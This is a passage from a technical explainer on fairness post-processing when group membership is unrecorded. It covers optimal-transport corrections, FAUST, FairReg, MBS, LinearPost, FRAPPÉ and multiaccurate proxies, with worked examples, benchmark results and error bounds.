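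The weights also give a simple test for parity: the d values in every salary bracket must add up to zero. A bracket with a positive total contains a larger share of b than of a. Someone with d = 0 doesn't affect any total, so their prediction can stay as it is.

### Moving predictions at the lowest cost

Optimal transport is the mathematics of rearranging one pile into the shape of another with as little total movement as possible. Here, candidates with positive d form one pile and candidates with negative d form the other. Each candidate adds weight |d| to their pile, at the position of their ordinary prediction. The employer has to move both piles into the same shape so that the weights cancel in every bracket, and it chooses the shape that adds the least squared error.

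Squared error is counted per person, but the piles are measured in weight. One unit of weight is 0.83 of a person if |d| is 1.2 and 2.5 people if |d| is 0.4, so moving it changes more people's predictions when their groups are uncertain. The squared error per unit of weight is therefore the squared change in the prediction divided by |d|.

The solution matches candidates in one pile with candidates in the other and gives matched candidates the same salary:

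corrected salary = (|d₂| × h₁ + |d₁| × h₂) / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

Suppose the first candidate has an ordinary prediction of $50,000 and a 20 percent chance of belonging to b, so |d₁| = 1.2. The second has an ordinary prediction of $40,000 and a 60 percent chance, so |d₂| = 0.4. In thousands of dollars, the formula gives both candidates a prediction of (0.4 × 50 + 1.2 × 40) / 1.6 = 42.5. The first candidate's prediction falls by $7,500 and the second's rises by $2,500. The first changes three times as much because that candidate's group is more certain.

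This is because three candidates like the second balance one like the first (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). The corrected salary of $42,500 is the average of $50,000, $40,000, $40,000 and $40,000. These four candidates include, on average, two members of each group.

Deciding whom to match with whom is the hard part. Divol and Gaucher prove that a single best prediction exists if the data have no clumps of identical candidates, but there is no general formula for the matching, so a computer has to find it.

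### Order within a group

One in five candidates like the first belongs to b, the group with lower salaries, and these candidates also lose $7,500. Lipton and co-authors' objection to attribute-blind decisions therefore applies to salaries too.

Divol and Gaucher prove that any attribute-blind correction that achieves parity must reverse the order of some pairs of people within the same group or tie them, if the ordinary predictions violate parity and nobody's group can be determined with certainty from their form.

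The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a correction keeps everyone in order within each group. Each corrected salary would then correspond to one original salary, and this correspondence would be the same in both groups because any form could come from a member of either. If the corrected salaries had the same distribution in both groups, the original salaries would too, and there would be nothing to correct. By contrast, the formula for recorded groups always keeps the order within each group.

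### One fair score for every threshold?

If a lender computed one fair score for each applicant, acceptance rates would be equal across groups at any threshold. But the decisions might not be the most accurate possible.

In the four-type example, the best rule with exact parity at a threshold of 0.50 accepts all of types 2 and 4 and two-thirds of type 1. If bad loans become slightly more expensive and the threshold rises to 0.54, the best rule accepts only types 1 and 4. A third of type 1 would get loans only because the lender had become stricter. No single score can reproduce both rules, because raising the threshold on a score never admits anyone who was rejected at the lower threshold.

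Divol and Gaucher show that if such reversals never happen, the best fair score for a person is the highest threshold at which the best yes-or-no rule would still accept them. If reversals do happen, applying a cutoff to the best fair score gives a suboptimal yes-or-no rule for at least one threshold. Reversals never happen when group membership is recorded.

### Rounding to a grid

In *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) avoid the matching problem with a method known as FairReg, which allows only predictions on an evenly spaced grid, such as every $1,000. Predicting a salary then becomes a choice among a limited number of options.

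FairReg keeps the share of each group that receives a given grid value within a set tolerance of the overall share. To do this, it sets a penalty for every combination of group and grid value and, as in Xian and Zhao's method, weights the penalties by the candidate's group probabilities. It then draws the candidate's salary at random, favouring values with a small squared error and a low penalty, so two candidates with identical forms can get different salaries.

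A finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds constraints. FairReg works with any number of groups, and each can have its own tolerance. Once the outcome model and auxiliary model exist, fitting the multipliers on the constraints requires only application forms, not anyone's recorded group or true salary.

### Two kinds of partial fairness

Exact parity can make predictions much less accurate, so an employer may want to close only part of the gap. In May 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues proposed FAUST, which adds an unfairness penalty to the squared error. The employer sets the size of the penalty, λ, and chooses between two ways of measuring unfairness.

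The first is the squared Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart matched predictions are. Narrowing a large gap reduces the penalty even if some of the gap remains, so every prediction moves part of the way. For the two candidates above, λ = 0.625 moves each prediction halfway, to $46,250 and $41,250.

The second measure, total variation, depends on how many people have different predictions from their matches, and ignores the size of the difference. Narrowing a gap without closing it achieves nothing, so FAUST either gives matched candidates the same salary or leaves both unchanged. It equalises them if

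(h₁ − h₂)² / (|d₁| + |d₂|) ≤ λ

The left side is 100/1.6 = 62.5 for the candidates at $50,000 and $40,000, and 250 for another pair with the same weights but predictions of $60,000 and $40,000. With λ = 100, both candidates in the first pair would get $42,500, while the second pair would keep their $20,000 gap.

Generali Lince and colleagues link the first measure to egalitarianism and the second to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The second comparison seems strained. Total variation leaves the widest gaps in place because they are hard to close, whether or not the people involved have enough.

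Another approach requires parity only in part of the salary range. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) applies it to the tails of the distribution, which would suit an employer worried mainly about who gets the very highest or lowest salaries.

Partial fairness also helps when the form contains little information about group membership. The formula for full parity depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so weights of 0.012 and 0.004 would also move both candidates to $42,500, even though their groups are almost completely uncertain, whereas the Wasserstein penalty with λ = 0.625 would keep them about $9,900 apart. In simulated data where the form contained almost no information about the group, full correction with FAUST moved nearly all predictions towards the overall average.

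### Tests on students and towns

To use FAUST, an employer computes h and d for a sample of people, finds the best matching, and trains a final model to predict the corrected salaries from h and d. That model can then predict corrected salaries for new candidates.

Generali Lince and colleagues tested it on two datasets. Law School has records of 20,649 students at 163 US law schools, and the task is to predict first-year grades with parity between White and non-White students. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict violent crime rates with parity between White-majority communities and the rest. The second dataset is weaker evidence about decisions on individuals because its groups consist of whole communities rather than people.

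The table compares FAUST with FairReg, with FRAPPÉ, which adds a learned correction to the original prediction, and with a method that assigns each person to a single guessed group and then applies the formula for recorded groups. Each method aims for full parity, and the results are averaged over ten random splits of the data. "Distance left" compares people at the same rank in the two groups, and "largest gap left" is the biggest difference in acceptance rates at any cutoff. Both are percentages of their values before correction.

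| Method | Law School: added squared error | Distance left | Largest gap left | Communities: added squared error | Distance left | Largest gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | 5% | 11% | 14% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| FairReg | 6% | 41% | 13% | 100% | 17% | 16% |
| FRAPPÉ | 52% | 68% | 17% | 137% | 35% | 49% |
| Hard guess | 3% | 37% | 44% | 71% | 23% | 27% |
| Recorded group | 3% | 11% | 13% | 64% | 13% | 17% |

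FAUST's clearest advantage over FairReg is that it leaves less distance between the groups. The two methods are about equal on the largest gap, and the difference in accuracy is unreliable. In a second comparison on Communities, also with linear models, FairReg had a slightly lower squared error (0.043 versus 0.045) but again left more distance between the groups.

The hard guess adds less error partly because it corrects less. On Law School it leaves 44 percent of the largest gap, about three times as much as FAUST leaves. The difference is bigger on a third dataset, Adult, where the hard guess leaves 88 percent of the largest gap between men and women and FAUST leaves 17 percent.

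A soft guess computes the corrected prediction for each group and averages the two, weighted by the person's group probabilities. It did no better on Law School, where it left 56 percent of the largest gap. Xian and Zhao also use weighted thresholds, but they choose their group thresholds knowing that the rule will average them, while the soft guess averages corrections designed for people whose groups are known.

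On Law School, the original model was only slightly better than predicting the same grade for every student. Its squared error was about 0.009, compared with 0.0101 for the constant prediction. FAUST increased the model's error by 5 percent, which removed a substantial part of that small advantage. FRAPPÉ did worse than the constant prediction, which would also have satisfied parity perfectly. On Communities, the squared error was 0.022 before correction, 0.045 with FAUST and 0.055 for a constant prediction, so FAUST removed about 70 percent of the model's improvement over a constant.

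The Wasserstein penalty generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the total variation penalty, even when Generali Lince and colleagues measured fairness by total variation. An employer would therefore need a reason other than this trade-off to prefer closing some gaps completely.

They also added random noise to the two estimates separately. Noise in the group probabilities made the groups look more alike, so FAUST corrected too little and the gap grew back towards its original size. Accuracy barely changed, so an employer that checked only accuracy would miss a bad auxiliary model. Noise in the ordinary predictions made them less accurate, but the gap stayed near zero.

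FAUST took 31 seconds to train on the Law School dataset, compared with 110 seconds for FairReg. The exact matching takes under two minutes for 20,000 people but about 45 minutes for 50,000. Splitting a larger sample into batches avoids this slowdown with little loss of accuracy.

### Only two groups

Divol and Gaucher's theory and the FAUST method both require exactly two groups, because a single signed number can only show which of two groups a person more likely belongs to. For Law School, this meant combining all non-White students into one group. Parity between White and non-White students could hide a large gap between, for example, Black and Asian students.

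Generali Lince and colleagues describe the extension to more than two groups as an open challenge. The extension is much easier when group membership is recorded. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) presents its method for two groups but notes that it generalises naturally to more. An employer that needs parity among several groups without recording membership can still use FairReg if it accepts rounded salaries and some randomness.

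## How well do these rules work when tested?

Rules based on estimated group probabilities have worked well on large datasets where the group is easy to predict. On photographs of faces, the bias-score rule cut gaps of 14 to 45 percentage points to 4 points or less and lowered accuracy by one to five points. The same rule did much worse on a small set of criminal records. In a study of college students that used a very poor group estimate, the corrected model missed more than 70 percent of struggling students, while the uncorrected model missed about half.

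### Hiding an attribute that is on record

Almost all of these tests use a dataset that records everyone's group. Researchers train the models on part of the data, apply the rule to other people with their groups hidden, and then use the recorded groups to measure the gap.

This makes the gap measurable, but the task is easier than a real lender's because the auxiliary model learns from a random sample of the same population that appears in the test. Outdated census tables and applicants from a different state make a real lender's estimates less accurate.

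Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. Adult contains US census records from the 1990s, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) add two newer datasets in *FRAPPÉ* because several papers have criticised both Adult and COMPAS.

### MBS on faces, incomes and criminal records

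Chen and colleagues ran their most detailed test of MBS on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs with yes-or-no labels. The model predicts whether a face has the label "attractive", "big nose" or "bags under eyes". The correction is meant to achieve equalized odds, either between men and women or between people labelled young and everyone else.

The table gives accuracy, then the larger of the two equalized odds gaps in percentage points. MBS had a tolerance of 1 point and had no access to the recorded group, which the method of Hardt and colleagues used.

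| Label and groups | No correction | MBS | Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 81.9%, gap 23.8 | 79.3%, gap 4.0 | 71.7%, gap 3.8 |
| Attractive, by age | 82.0%, gap 24.7 | 76.9%, gap 2.0 | 71.4%, gap 3.4 |
| Big nose, by sex | 84.1%, gap 44.9 | 83.2%, gap 1.7 | 78.2%, gap 0.5 |
| Big nose, by age | 84.5%, gap 21.0 | 83.6%, gap 2.4 | 80.1%, gap 1.3 |
| Bags under eyes, by sex | 85.2%, gap 19.0 | 83.1%, gap 1.7 | 80.2%, gap 1.7 |
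| Bags under eyes, by age | 85.6%, gap 13.7 | 83.6%, gap 1.8 | 81.7%, gap 1.6 |

MBS was 2 to 8 points more accurate than the method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses the true group, and the remaining gaps were similar. That method uses only the model's prediction and the group, so if the model is more accurate for one group, the method may have to add random errors to that group's decisions. MBS can use the rest of the photograph to choose which decisions to reverse. Hiding the group can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because a rule with access to the group doesn't have to use it. Sex was also barely hidden in this test, because the auxiliary model identified it correctly in more than 95 percent of photographs.

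MBS met the 1-point tolerance on the validation photographs in all six tasks, but on new photographs the gap was always larger than 1 point. For attractiveness by sex, the 1-point tolerance left a larger gap (4.0 points) than the 5-point tolerance (2.2 points).

On Adult, Chen and colleagues trained on 30,000 people and chose the cutoff using another 5,000. They tried tolerances of 10, 5 and 1 points for the demographic parity gap between men and women. On new people, the gap was below or close to each tolerance, and accuracy stayed at about 81 percent or higher. MBS was also consistently more accurate than a method that retrains the whole model with a fairness constraint.

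On COMPAS, accuracy fell sharply as the tolerance tightened, and the gaps on new people were often far from the tolerance. A method that uses the defendant's recorded race did better. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small dataset, which has only 5,278 people, 1,056 of them in the validation sample. If that sample is split evenly between the two groups and about half of each group is accepted, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of 5.

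### LinearPost at strict tolerances

Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with MBS and three other methods. None of the methods used the recorded group at test time. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used two much larger datasets. ACSIncome, a newer version of Adult, covers 1.66 million people. BiasBios has 393,423 short biographies, and the task is to identify each person's job from 28 options. Fairness is assessed between men and women.

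LinearPost had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in most cases. Its lead was clearest when there were more than two possible predictions, as in BiasBios or in a version of ACSIncome with five income bands and five racial groups. MBS, which handles only yes-or-no predictions, sometimes reached smaller gaps than LinearPost but took much longer to run because it searches for its cutoffs by trial and error.

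Methods that build fairness into model training were sometimes more accurate, but usually couldn't make the gaps as small. Another post-processing method, FairProjection, ran out of memory when run with equalized odds as the goal and more than two outcomes. The number of constraints grows quickly in that setting. On BiasBios, for example, LinearPost's linear program needs 3,136.

At strict tolerances, LinearPost's accuracy dropped faster. The real gap also stopped shrinking in step with the tolerance, although the method still met the tolerance on the sample used for fitting. Xian and Zhao give two reasons. With a very small tolerance, the weights fit chance patterns in the sample too closely, which more data would help to fix. Errors in the estimated group probabilities can also leave part of the real gap open. Some of the accuracy loss is normal when closing the last part of a gap, as in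 the four-type example. A lender that demands a 1-point gap may therefore lose accuracy and still have a larger real gap.

### Weaker estimates of the group

Chen and colleagues made their estimates worse in three ways. In the first test, they added random noise to both the outcome and group probabilities, ranging from −0.1 to +0.2 at the highest level. On Adult and CelebA, the gaps stayed below or near the tolerance, and accuracy usually fell by less than a point. The MBS cutoff is chosen using recorded groups, which probably explains much of this robustness.

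The second test used an auxiliary model for CelebA with restricted training. The model's accuracy at identifying sex fell only from about 97 percent to about 96, so the test provides little evidence about weak models.

The third test is more informative. Instead of training an auxiliary model, it used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The test compared each photograph with four phrases, such as "a photo of Attractive Male", and turned the similarities into probabilities. At a tolerance of 5 points, the gap fell from 24.1 points to 1.0, and accuracy was 79.9 percent. With the auxiliary model trained on CelebA, the gap had been 2.2 points and accuracy 80.1 percent. This is good evidence that a lender could use an auxiliary model that someone else trained on different data. However, sex is much easier to recognise in a photograph than in a loan application, and the cutoff still came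 from a sample with recorded groups.

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost with calibrated and uncalibrated estimates. Calibration often led to smaller gaps, higher accuracy or both, but not consistently across datasets, models and fairness criteria. The test may understate the benefit of calibration because they calibrated the estimates on the same people they used to fit the correction, and they say a separate sample would be better.

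Models that receive the recorded group were generally more accurate than attribute-blind models. Their gaps were larger before correction but, in most cases, smaller after it. Having to estimate the group therefore usually makes the correction less effective, even when the auxiliary model comes from the right population.

### A learned correction for scarce group labels

FRAPPÉ, the method of Țifrea and colleagues, doesn't estimate group probabilities at all. It trains a small model, T, that looks at the form and produces a number to add to the original prediction:

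corrected score = original score + T(x)

For yes-or-no decisions, the scores are log-odds, so a score of zero means a probability of 50 percent. Adding to the log-odds has the same effect as giving each person their own threshold. In the four-type example, LinearPost used a threshold of 0.433 for type 2. Adding 0.27 to these applicants' log-odds and keeping the threshold at 0.5 gives the same decisions.

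FRAPPÉ chooses T to minimise

average change in the predictions + λ × unfairness

where λ sets how much fairness matters. Measuring the change in the predictions requires only application forms. Measuring unfairness requires people whose groups are on record, but there can be far fewer of them. Once the lender has trained T, it needs only the form of each new applicant.

Țifrea and colleagues tested this on Adult by keeping the group labels for only a fraction of the training data. They compared FRAPPÉ with MinDiff, which uses the same measure of unfairness but trains the whole model at once. The two did about equally well with all the labels, but with few labels, MinDiff fitted the labelled people too closely. Stopping the training early prevented this but made the model worse at predicting income. MinDiff was then hardly better than a trivial method that gives the favourable outcome to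 randomly chosen people. FRAPPÉ reached equally small gaps in false positive rates and remained much more accurate, because its outcome model had already learned from all the data. The result is promising for lenders with a small survey of past customers, but it comes from a single dataset.

With full labels, FRAPPÉ left equalized odds gaps 32 to 53 percent smaller than FairProjection's on four datasets, with almost the same prediction error. But FRAPPÉ did worse than both FAUST and FairReg in the salary-style tests by Generali Lince and colleagues. Each of these methods tends to do best in its inventors' own tests, so their rankings are weaker evidence than the finding that a correction reduces the gap.

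The learned correction also differs between people in the same group. Among records of the same sex in the Adult dataset, its size varied with marital status and family relationship. Țifrea and colleagues consider this an advantage because those features help to predict income. But it also means that a woman's correction depends partly on whether she is married, which is the kind of treatment Lipton and co-authors objected to.

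### When a quarter of the labels are wrong

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), a Georgetown University study, tested six corrections on COMPAS and on credit card default data to see how accurate guessed groups need to be. In each dataset, the researchers reversed the recorded race or sex for 11 different shares of people, from 0% to 100%. All six corrections use hard labels, so the study tests the shortcut of guessing each person's group, not rules that use probabilities.

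The tests measured fairness by dividing the lower group acceptance rate by the higher one. A ratio of 1 means exact parity, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is acceptable.

The benefit shrank gradually as the labels got worse. With 25 percent of labels wrong, all six corrections still gave fairer results than no correction. With more than 50 percent wrong, the four methods that use labels only in training became much less fair, because they gave extra weight to the wrong group. The accuracy of the main predictions hardly changed, as in the noise tests of FAUST.

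The researchers recommend using guessed groups only if at least 75 percent of the guesses are right. They also tried 70 and 80 percent and found that fairness changed in proportion to accuracy, so 75 percent isn't a sharp limit. Group-specific thresholds, the method of Hardt and colleagues, gave the fairest results when more than 90 percent of guesses were right, but were among the most sensitive to wrong guesses. The least sensitive method changes the input features so that their distributions match across groups.

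A lender may not be able to predict group membership with 75 percent accuracy. When Navya and colleagues predicted sex from the other columns of the Taiwanese credit card data, their AUC was 0.65, which implies that they could classify at most about 65 percent of people correctly, averaged across the two sexes.

The Georgetown researchers also tested guesses from real models. They predicted the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets, and used three existing models to guess each politician's sex. The most accurate model was right 76.5 percent of the time, averaged across the sexes, and all three were more accurate for men. Without correction, the fairness ratio was 0.52. The best correction raised it to 0.73 with guessed sex and 0.94 with recorded sex. Using guesses therefore achieved about half the improvement that recorded sex did, and left the ratio below 0.8. The test set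 contained only about 150 politicians, so these figures are rough.

Concentrating the errors in one group made little difference in the simulations. But the researchers chose at random which labels would be wrong within each group, so the simulations don't cover errors that vary with income, as BISG's do.

### A group estimate made from the score alone

Colleges often buy early warning systems that predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. The college usually sees the predictions but can't inspect or change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a replica of such a system from the records of 168,550 students at a college in Ontario, Canada. They tried six corrections that leave the model unchanged.

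One of the six was MBS, with equalized odds as the goal and a minimum level of accuracy. The group estimate came only from the model's predicted probability of success. Two students with the same predicted probability therefore had the same estimated probability of being a woman and the same bias score, however different their records were. As a result, MBS could only reverse decisions for everyone in a band of predicted probabilities, not just for the students in it who were more likely to belong to the group that was behind.

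The table shows what happened when the correction aimed for fairness by sex.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students flagged for help | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| Successful students flagged | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Unsuccessful students flagged | 44% | 16% | 59% | 27% |

The gaps narrowed. Among students who didn't succeed, the difference between men and women fell from 15.5 points to 10.3. But MBS achieved this by predicting success for almost everyone. This left only about 6 percent of students on the advisers' lists, although the college could help between 8 and 25 percent. McConvey and colleagues call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve the reported gaps but leave students no better off or make them worse off.

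For age, MBS changed almost nothing. The model continued to miss 43 percent of unsuccessful students under 25 and 67 percent of those over 35. For domestic and international students, MBS couldn't meet a 5-point tolerance, and strict enforcement made it predict that no student would succeed.

Using recorded group membership didn't guarantee a good result either. Two of the other corrections treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model predicted success for 92 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of domestic students. One of the two corrections widened that gap from 16 percentage points to 21. MBS avoids this mistake because it measures which group is disadvantaged before it changes any decisions.

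The MBS results are a reason for caution about auxiliary models that use only the outcome score, but they don't show how much of the harm came from the poor group estimate. The required minimum accuracy and the need to handle more than two groups may also have contributed. The college had 46 pieces of information about each student, enough for a much better estimate, but the main comparison doesn't include a version of MBS that uses them.

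## What happens to the fairness guarantee when the estimate is wrong?

If the group probabilities are exactly right, LinearPost keeps the gap between groups within the lender's tolerance. Xian and Zhao proved that if the probabilities are wrong, the true gap can exceed the tolerance by at most their average error, scaled for the size of each group. How close the gap comes to this limit depends on whether the errors cancel out among the people the lender accepts.

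### How far the gap can drift

LinearPost estimates group b's acceptance rate as a weighted average over all applicants. Each applicant's weight is their estimated probability of belonging to b, divided by the average estimated probability. The true probabilities would give b's real acceptance rate, so what matters is how far the two sets of weights differ:

error for b = average of | estimated P(b|x) / estimated P(b) − P(b|x) / P(b) |

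If ε is the larger of the errors for a and b, then

true gap ≤ tolerance + ε

This is because the estimated and true weights both average 1, so the overestimates and underestimates are equal in total. The worst case is a rule that accepts everyone whose weight is too high and rejects everyone whose weight is too low. The lender then misjudges the group's acceptance rate by half the error in the weights. It can misjudge both groups in opposite directions, and the two errors then add up to ε.

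Suppose the auxiliary model in the four-type example is overconfident. It still gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for belonging to b, but the true ones are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The lender applies the rule for exact parity.

| Type | Estimated probability of b | True probability of b | Share accepted | Members of b accepted | Members of a accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Two-thirds | 46.7 of 70 | 20 of 30 |
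| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | All | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | None | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | All | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 |
| All | | | | 68.3% | 65% |

The correction overshoots, and b ends up 3.3 points ahead. The weights are off by 0.2 for types 1 and 4 and correct for types 2 and 3, so ε is 0.1 and the limit is 10 points. The true gap is below the limit because the lender accepts most of types 1 and 4, so its overestimate of b's share of type 1 partly offsets its underestimate of b's share of type 4. If it accepted only type 4, its estimate of the gap would be off by the full 10 points.

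The overconfidence also lowers accuracy. With the true probabilities, the lender would accept only half of type 1 and be right 55 percent of the time instead of 53.3 percent.

The limit on ε is much looser for small groups. Xian and Zhao show that ε is at most twice the average error in the probabilities, divided by the group's share of applicants. If the probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, the limit is 8 points for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 40 points for a group that makes up a tenth.

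The lender also introduces some sampling error by computing its thresholds from a limited number of application forms. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of forms, so halving the error takes four times as many.

### The cost of a strict tolerance

Under demographic parity, errors in the repayment score reduce accuracy but don't affect the guarantee on the gap between groups. If the estimated chance of repaying is off by 3 percentage points on average, the lender's error rate is at most 6 percentage points higher than that of the best fair rule. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare groups defined partly by repayment, so errors in predicting repayment can also widen the gap.

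Errors in the group probabilities can reduce accuracy too, and the limit on this loss depends on the tolerance:

extra mistakes ≤ 2ε / (tolerance + ε)

When ε is much smaller than the tolerance, this limit on the loss is roughly 2ε divided by the tolerance, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the limit. Xian and Zhao constructed cases where the loss is a quarter of this limit, so the loss can actually grow as the tolerance shrinks.

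In one such case, half of the applicants always repay and half never do, and the lender can tell them apart perfectly. Groups a and b are the same size, and b makes up 49.5 percent of those who repay and 50.5 percent of those who don't. Accepting exactly the good borrowers leaves a gap of 1 point between the groups' acceptance rates, which the lender tolerates. But its auxiliary model gives 49 and 51 percent, so the gap appears to be 2 points. To bring it down to 1 point, the lender could accept half of the bad borrowers at random. A quarter of its decisions would then be wrong because of an error of half a percentage point in the group probabilities.

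If the true gap and the tolerance were both 10 points, an error of the same size would make only 4.5 percent of decisions wrong. The example is extreme, since few lenders can predict repayment perfectly, but it helps explain why LinearPost's accuracy dropped faster at strict tolerances in tests.

### Right on average and still unfair

Calibration alone isn't enough to protect the fairness guarantee. Suppose the true probabilities are again 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the auxiliary model can't distinguish type 1 from type 2, or type 3 from type 4, so it gives types 1 and 2 a probability of 0.7 and types 3 and 4 a probability of 0.3. This model is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 people in types 1 and 2 belong to b, as do 60 of the 200 in types 3 and 4.

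With these estimates, the lender accepts type 2 and rejects type 3. The estimated gap falls to zero, so the lender stops with types 2 and 4 accepted. But it has accepted 80 members of b and 120 of a, so the true gap is 20 points. Every weight is off by 0.2, so ε is also 20 points, and the true gap is as large as the theorem allows.

These are the same decisions the lender reached by guessing each person's group, and they fail for the same reason. The errors cancel over everyone with the same estimate, but not over the people the lender accepts.

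Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed in 2018, is a stricter condition that rules this out. It requires calibration within many subsets of people as well as overall. Xian and Zhao use subsets of people who have the same outcome score and estimated group probabilities. They prove that if the average estimate is right within each subset, the true gap is at most the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the lender gets exact parity even if the estimates are wrong for individuals.

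This works because LinearPost treats everyone in such a subset alike, apart from breaking ties. The number of b members it accepts from the subset therefore depends only on how many b members the subset contains. Suppose half of the 100 people in type 2 have a 90 percent chance of belonging to b and the other half have a 30 percent chance. An estimate of 0.6 is wrong for all of them, but the lender accepts them all, including 60 members of b, as it expected. Better estimates might still let the lender reach parity with fewer mistakes, because multicalibration protects the guarantee about the gap but doesn't ensure that the decisions are as accurate as possible.

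BISG's income-related errors probably fail this condition, because they are unlikely to cancel out among people with the same repayment score.

Multicalibration is hard to check because few people have exactly the same two scores. A lender could sort applicants into ten bands of repayment score and ten bands of group probability, making 100 cells. With 5,000 people whose groups are on record, the average cell would contain 50 people, and the measured share of b in it would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. With about 1,000 people, the error would be up to 16 points.

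Xian and Zhao calibrated a single model that predicts group and outcome together. If the people who get the same set of probabilities actually occur in those proportions, multicalibration follows. But the standard calibration tools they used adjust each class separately, which doesn't guarantee that the proportions will match. That may be one reason calibration helped in many of their tests but not all.

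### Estimates that only need to be right for certain sets

The organisation that has group records may not be the one making the decisions. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this organisation train a model to estimate group probabilities and pass it on to lenders or employers that have no group records. The lenders or employers then use the estimates to train a fair decision model, which doesn't need a group probability for each new applicant.

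The auxiliary model has to satisfy multiaccuracy, which means its average estimate must be correct within each of a large collection of sets of people. This is weaker than multicalibration, which also requires the average to be correct among people in a set who receive the same estimate. The sets depend on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, each set contains the people who would be accepted by one of the decision models the lender might choose, with one set for every such model. For equal error rates, each set contains the people for whom a possible model would be wrong.

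The model that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 fails this test if the lender might accept types 2 and 4. Its estimates imply that 100 of those 200 people belong to b, when only 80 do. But the same model would pass for a lender that always treated types 1 and 2 alike and types 3 and 4 alike. Crude estimates can be enough if the possible decision models are simple.

The organisation needs only people's forms and groups to achieve demographic parity, but for equal error rates it also needs their outcomes, because without them it can't tell which decisions are wrong. If it doesn't know which outcome a lender will want to predict, it needs a sample of likely outcomes, or it must assume that the outcome follows a rule from some limited family.

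The algorithm repeatedly searches for the decision model whose group error rates are estimated least accurately, then refits the auxiliary model to improve those estimates. If the estimated error rate for each group is within 1 percentage point of the true rate for every possible decision model, a lender that equalises the estimated rates ends up with true rates that differ by at most 2 percentage points between groups.

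Diana and colleagues tested this on six prediction tasks using census survey data from New York State, with between 39,828 and 196,104 people per task. They used linear models and tried to equalise error rates by race, sex and age. They reported three of these tests in most detail, all of which predict whether someone earns more than $50,000:

- **Age:** The results were almost the same as with recorded ages. The gap in error rates fell from about 5 points to nearly zero, while the overall error rate rose from about 25 to 29 percent. Hard guesses couldn't get the gap below about 1 point.
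- **Race:** The gap was about 0.3 points larger than with recorded race, and the error rate was about 1 point higher.
- **Sex:** The smallest gap was about 0.7 points larger than with recorded sex. Hard guesses achieved a smaller gap but were less accurate.

These gaps were small to begin with, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method would handle a gap of 20 or 40 points. An ordinary linear regression without the multiaccuracy constraints also often worked well. On some of the other tasks, the method failed to produce a fair model, but Diana and colleagues could detect each failure during training.

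### Training that allows for wrong labels

Some lenders have only a group label for each person that may be wrong, and some idea of how often such labels are wrong. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces two ways to train a fair model from these labels.

One method requires only an upper limit on the share of each group that is mislabelled. If the limit is 20 percent, the lender considers every group that could differ from the labelled one by up to that much, and trains a model that would be fair to all of them. This is safe but very cautious, because most of those groups look nothing like the real one.

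The other method needs a small dataset that records people's real groups and their group labels, but it doesn't need outcomes. The lender uses this dataset to estimate, for example, that 70 percent of people labelled b really belong to b. It then trains a model that is fair under every assignment of people to groups that fits these estimates. The estimates rule out more of the possible assignments, so the model can be more accurate. But the version with a mathematical guarantee is often too slow to run, and the practical version doesn't have one.

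Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult data, with three racial groups, and on the Taiwanese credit data, with three levels of education. They randomly gave 10 to 50 percent of people the wrong group label. Both methods met the fairness requirement for the real groups on average at every noise level, while a model that treated the labels as correct violated it more as the noise increased. However, the two methods had higher error rates, which grew with the noise and were generally worse for the more cautious method.

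However, these tests had little unfairness to correct, even with the real groups available. On the Adult dataset, the model with no fairness constraint exceeded the permitted gap by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) take a less cautious approach. They assume that each group's labels are wrong at a known rate below 50 percent, and that within a group the errors are random. The lender can then work backwards from the labels to the real acceptance rates. If e_a is the share of group a labelled b, and e_b is the share of group b labelled a, then

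members of b accepted = [(1 − e_a) × (accepted and labelled b) − e_a × (accepted and labelled a)] / (1 − e_a − e_b)

In the earlier example, 100 good borrowers belong to each group and the lender accepts 80 from a and 40 from b. With 30 percent of labels wrong, it accepts 68 people labelled a and 52 labelled b. The formula gives (0.7 × 52 − 0.3 × 68) / 0.4 = 40, the true number accepted from b. During training, the lender applies its fairness constraint to these corrected rates.

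If the lender believed that only 20 percent of labels were wrong, it would estimate the gap at 27 points instead of 40. Celis and colleagues show that, for two groups and equal acceptance rates, the loss of fairness is at most proportional to the error in the assumed rates.

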